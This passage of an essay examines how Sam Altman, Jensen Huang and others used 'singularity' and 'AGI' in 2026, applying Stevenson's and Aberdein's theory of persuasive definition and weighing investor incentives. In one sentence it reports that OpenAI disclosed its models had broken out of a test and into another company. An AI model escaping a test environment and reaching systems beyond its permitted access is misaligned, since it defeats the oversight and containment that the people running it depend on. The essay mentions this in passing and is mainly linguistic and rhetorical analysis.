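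Hassabis's phrase, "the foothills of the singularity," is easier to defend. It implies that the singularity is a definite thing that lies ahead, so it is compatible with the classical definition and with the fact that no AI had met that definition. Marcus called the phrase "safer," but it is safer partly because it is vague about how far away the singularity is. Tom's Hardware notes that neither Hassabis nor Altman named a threshold that would settle the question.

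Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI that summer as "made up," according to The Week. But in March he had said that AI had already reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI about as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’*, reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and suggested five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the interview he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

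Huang was not contradicting himself, because an AI could pass Fridman's test without improving itself or surpassing people at most things. His claim was also better than Altman's in one way, because Fridman had stated the definition, so listeners could see how little it required and check whether AI had met it. AI had not met stricter standards. When researchers led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scored AI models in ten areas of human ability, GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 57%.

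In September Huang again claimed that AGI had arrived, writing on X that OpenAI's new Astra model had achieved it after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. He didn't mention the billion-dollar company this time, so the claim could no longer be tested, even by the odd standard he had used in March. According to Roytburg, Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim.

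The history of "AGI" also shows when it is worth arguing over a word. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft commercial rights to its models up to the point of AGI, and that a clause from 2023 defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A great deal of money therefore depended on the verbal question of whether a model counted as AGI. Chalmers gives contracts as one of the cases in which words matter. "Singularity" fits another of his cases, words with strong associations, such as "torture," where people's attitude to an act depends on whether the word applies to it.

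### Persuasive definition

In 1938 Stevenson described *persuasive definition*, a form of argument that exploits such associations. Someone gives a familiar word a new meaning but keeps the feelings that go with it, so that people transfer those feelings to a new object. Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1997) quotes a comic example from Aldous Huxley in which brewers praise "true temperance," by which they mean a bottle of claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

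Altman's use of "singularity" fits this description only in part. People associate the word with history reaching its greatest turning point, and with the fear that they will lose control of it. He kept the first association and tried to remove the second by describing the singularity as "hugely positive." Changing the feelings attached to a word is a separate technique, which Stevenson called persuasive *quasi*-definition, and Altman seems to have used some of both.

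Altman had something to gain. OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public, and one reader of Tom's Hardware commented that he needed to keep investors interested until then. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, and it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on computing up to 2030. A company with such plans has good reason to tell investors that they are living through a turning point in history. Crowcroft accused Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat," and of deliberately confusing the singularity with AGI and with uploading minds to computers. In April, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) had complained that many of Altman's statements sounded more like pitches than like serious thought about the future, and that his essay made AI seem "all upside."

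But the incentive doesn't explain why he chose this word. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in 2026, and Amodei preferred to speak of "the AI exponential." In 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Altman had already described a gradual transformation. It is also unclear whether such declarations impress investors much. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after Huang declared AGI in March and 2% after he did so again in September. Shares of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, jumped 15% in September, but the analyst Gil Luria attributed the rise in shares of companies tied to OpenAI to Astra itself, which had put OpenAI back in the lead. Even if Altman had a motive for making the claim, that wouldn't be evidence that it is false.

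Altman's attack on his rivals' "quite terrifying" visions of the future is more revealing. If the singularity has arrived and life goes on as usual, the people who warned about it look foolish. But they were warning about singularity₁, and at most singularity₂ had arrived by July 2026. Using the calm of that month to dismiss their warnings confuses the two meanings. Altman did not say in any published quotation that the calm proved the warnings wrong, but his listeners could easily have drawn that conclusion.

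Stevenson did not think that persuasive definitions are always wrong, and Aberdein proposes a way to tell when they are acceptable. His example is Gandhi, who defined victory so that the defeated person does not hate the victor. Listeners recognise that Gandhi is proposing a different way to think about winning, not misunderstanding the word, and they can ask him for his reasons. Aberdein requires speakers to make clear that the new meaning depends on a theory of their own and to be ready to justify it, though he asks less of an aphorism than of a serious argument.

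By this standard, Altman's 2025 essay was mostly legitimate. He put "gentle" in the title, which warned readers that he was departing from the usual meaning, and he explained the feedback loops he had in mind. Nearly 600,000 people read it, according to Ars Technica. His July remark was less legitimate. None of the published quotations refers to the essay or explains how his meaning differs from the usual one, and at least four news outlets took him to be making the classical claim or something close to it. The interview was casual, and the journalists could have looked up the essay, but the head of OpenAI could have foreseen how people would understand the word, especially in the week when his company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into another company.

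### In defence of the gradual sense

Altman's defenders can say that words change their meanings all the time, often for good reasons. Aberdein's example is "planet." To followers of Ptolemy, planets moved around the earth, and to followers of Copernicus they moved around the sun. Both groups were still talking about the same things, because they could point at the same lights in the sky. Nobody can point at a singularity, so anyone who redefines the word has to show that some core of the old meaning remains. In Ulam's sentence of 1958, the core was accelerating technology and an end to human affairs as people knew them. Altman's sense includes the acceleration, but it is less clear that it includes the ending, since he expects people to find each stage manageable.

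Altman's defenders can also appeal to Kurzweil, whose book described the Singularity as a period on a smooth curve. The gradual sense was therefore about twenty years old when Altman took it up, and critics who treat it as his invention are mistaken. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual singularity with Kurzweil's, which he describes as "an unmistakable break" after which nobody can predict progress, but that description doesn't match Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil offers less support for Altman's use of the word "in," because he placed the Singularity itself in 2045.

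The best argument for the gradual sense is that a slow transformation could be enormously important, and people need a word for it. Axios points out that even if AI improved explosively inside the laboratories, companies would still have to reorganise their work and governments would have to acquire expertise. The same article quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who is responsible for technology and society at Google, warning that AI is advancing too fast for existing political, economic and legal institutions to absorb. That problem doesn't depend on superintelligence. If people reserve "singularity" for the day a machine escapes all control, they may too easily answer "not yet" and stop paying attention.

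But this argument only supports having a name, and doesn't explain why the name should be "singularity." Aberdein thinks that someone who redefines a word should be able to say why he didn't choose a new word instead. Altman had several alternatives. "Slow takeoff" was already in use, Amodei had "the AI exponential," and Altman himself had written about "the merge" in 2017. He suggested then that people might be avoiding "singularity" because it "implies a single moment in time." On the podcast nine years later, he said "This is the moment" right after the sentence in which he used "singularity."
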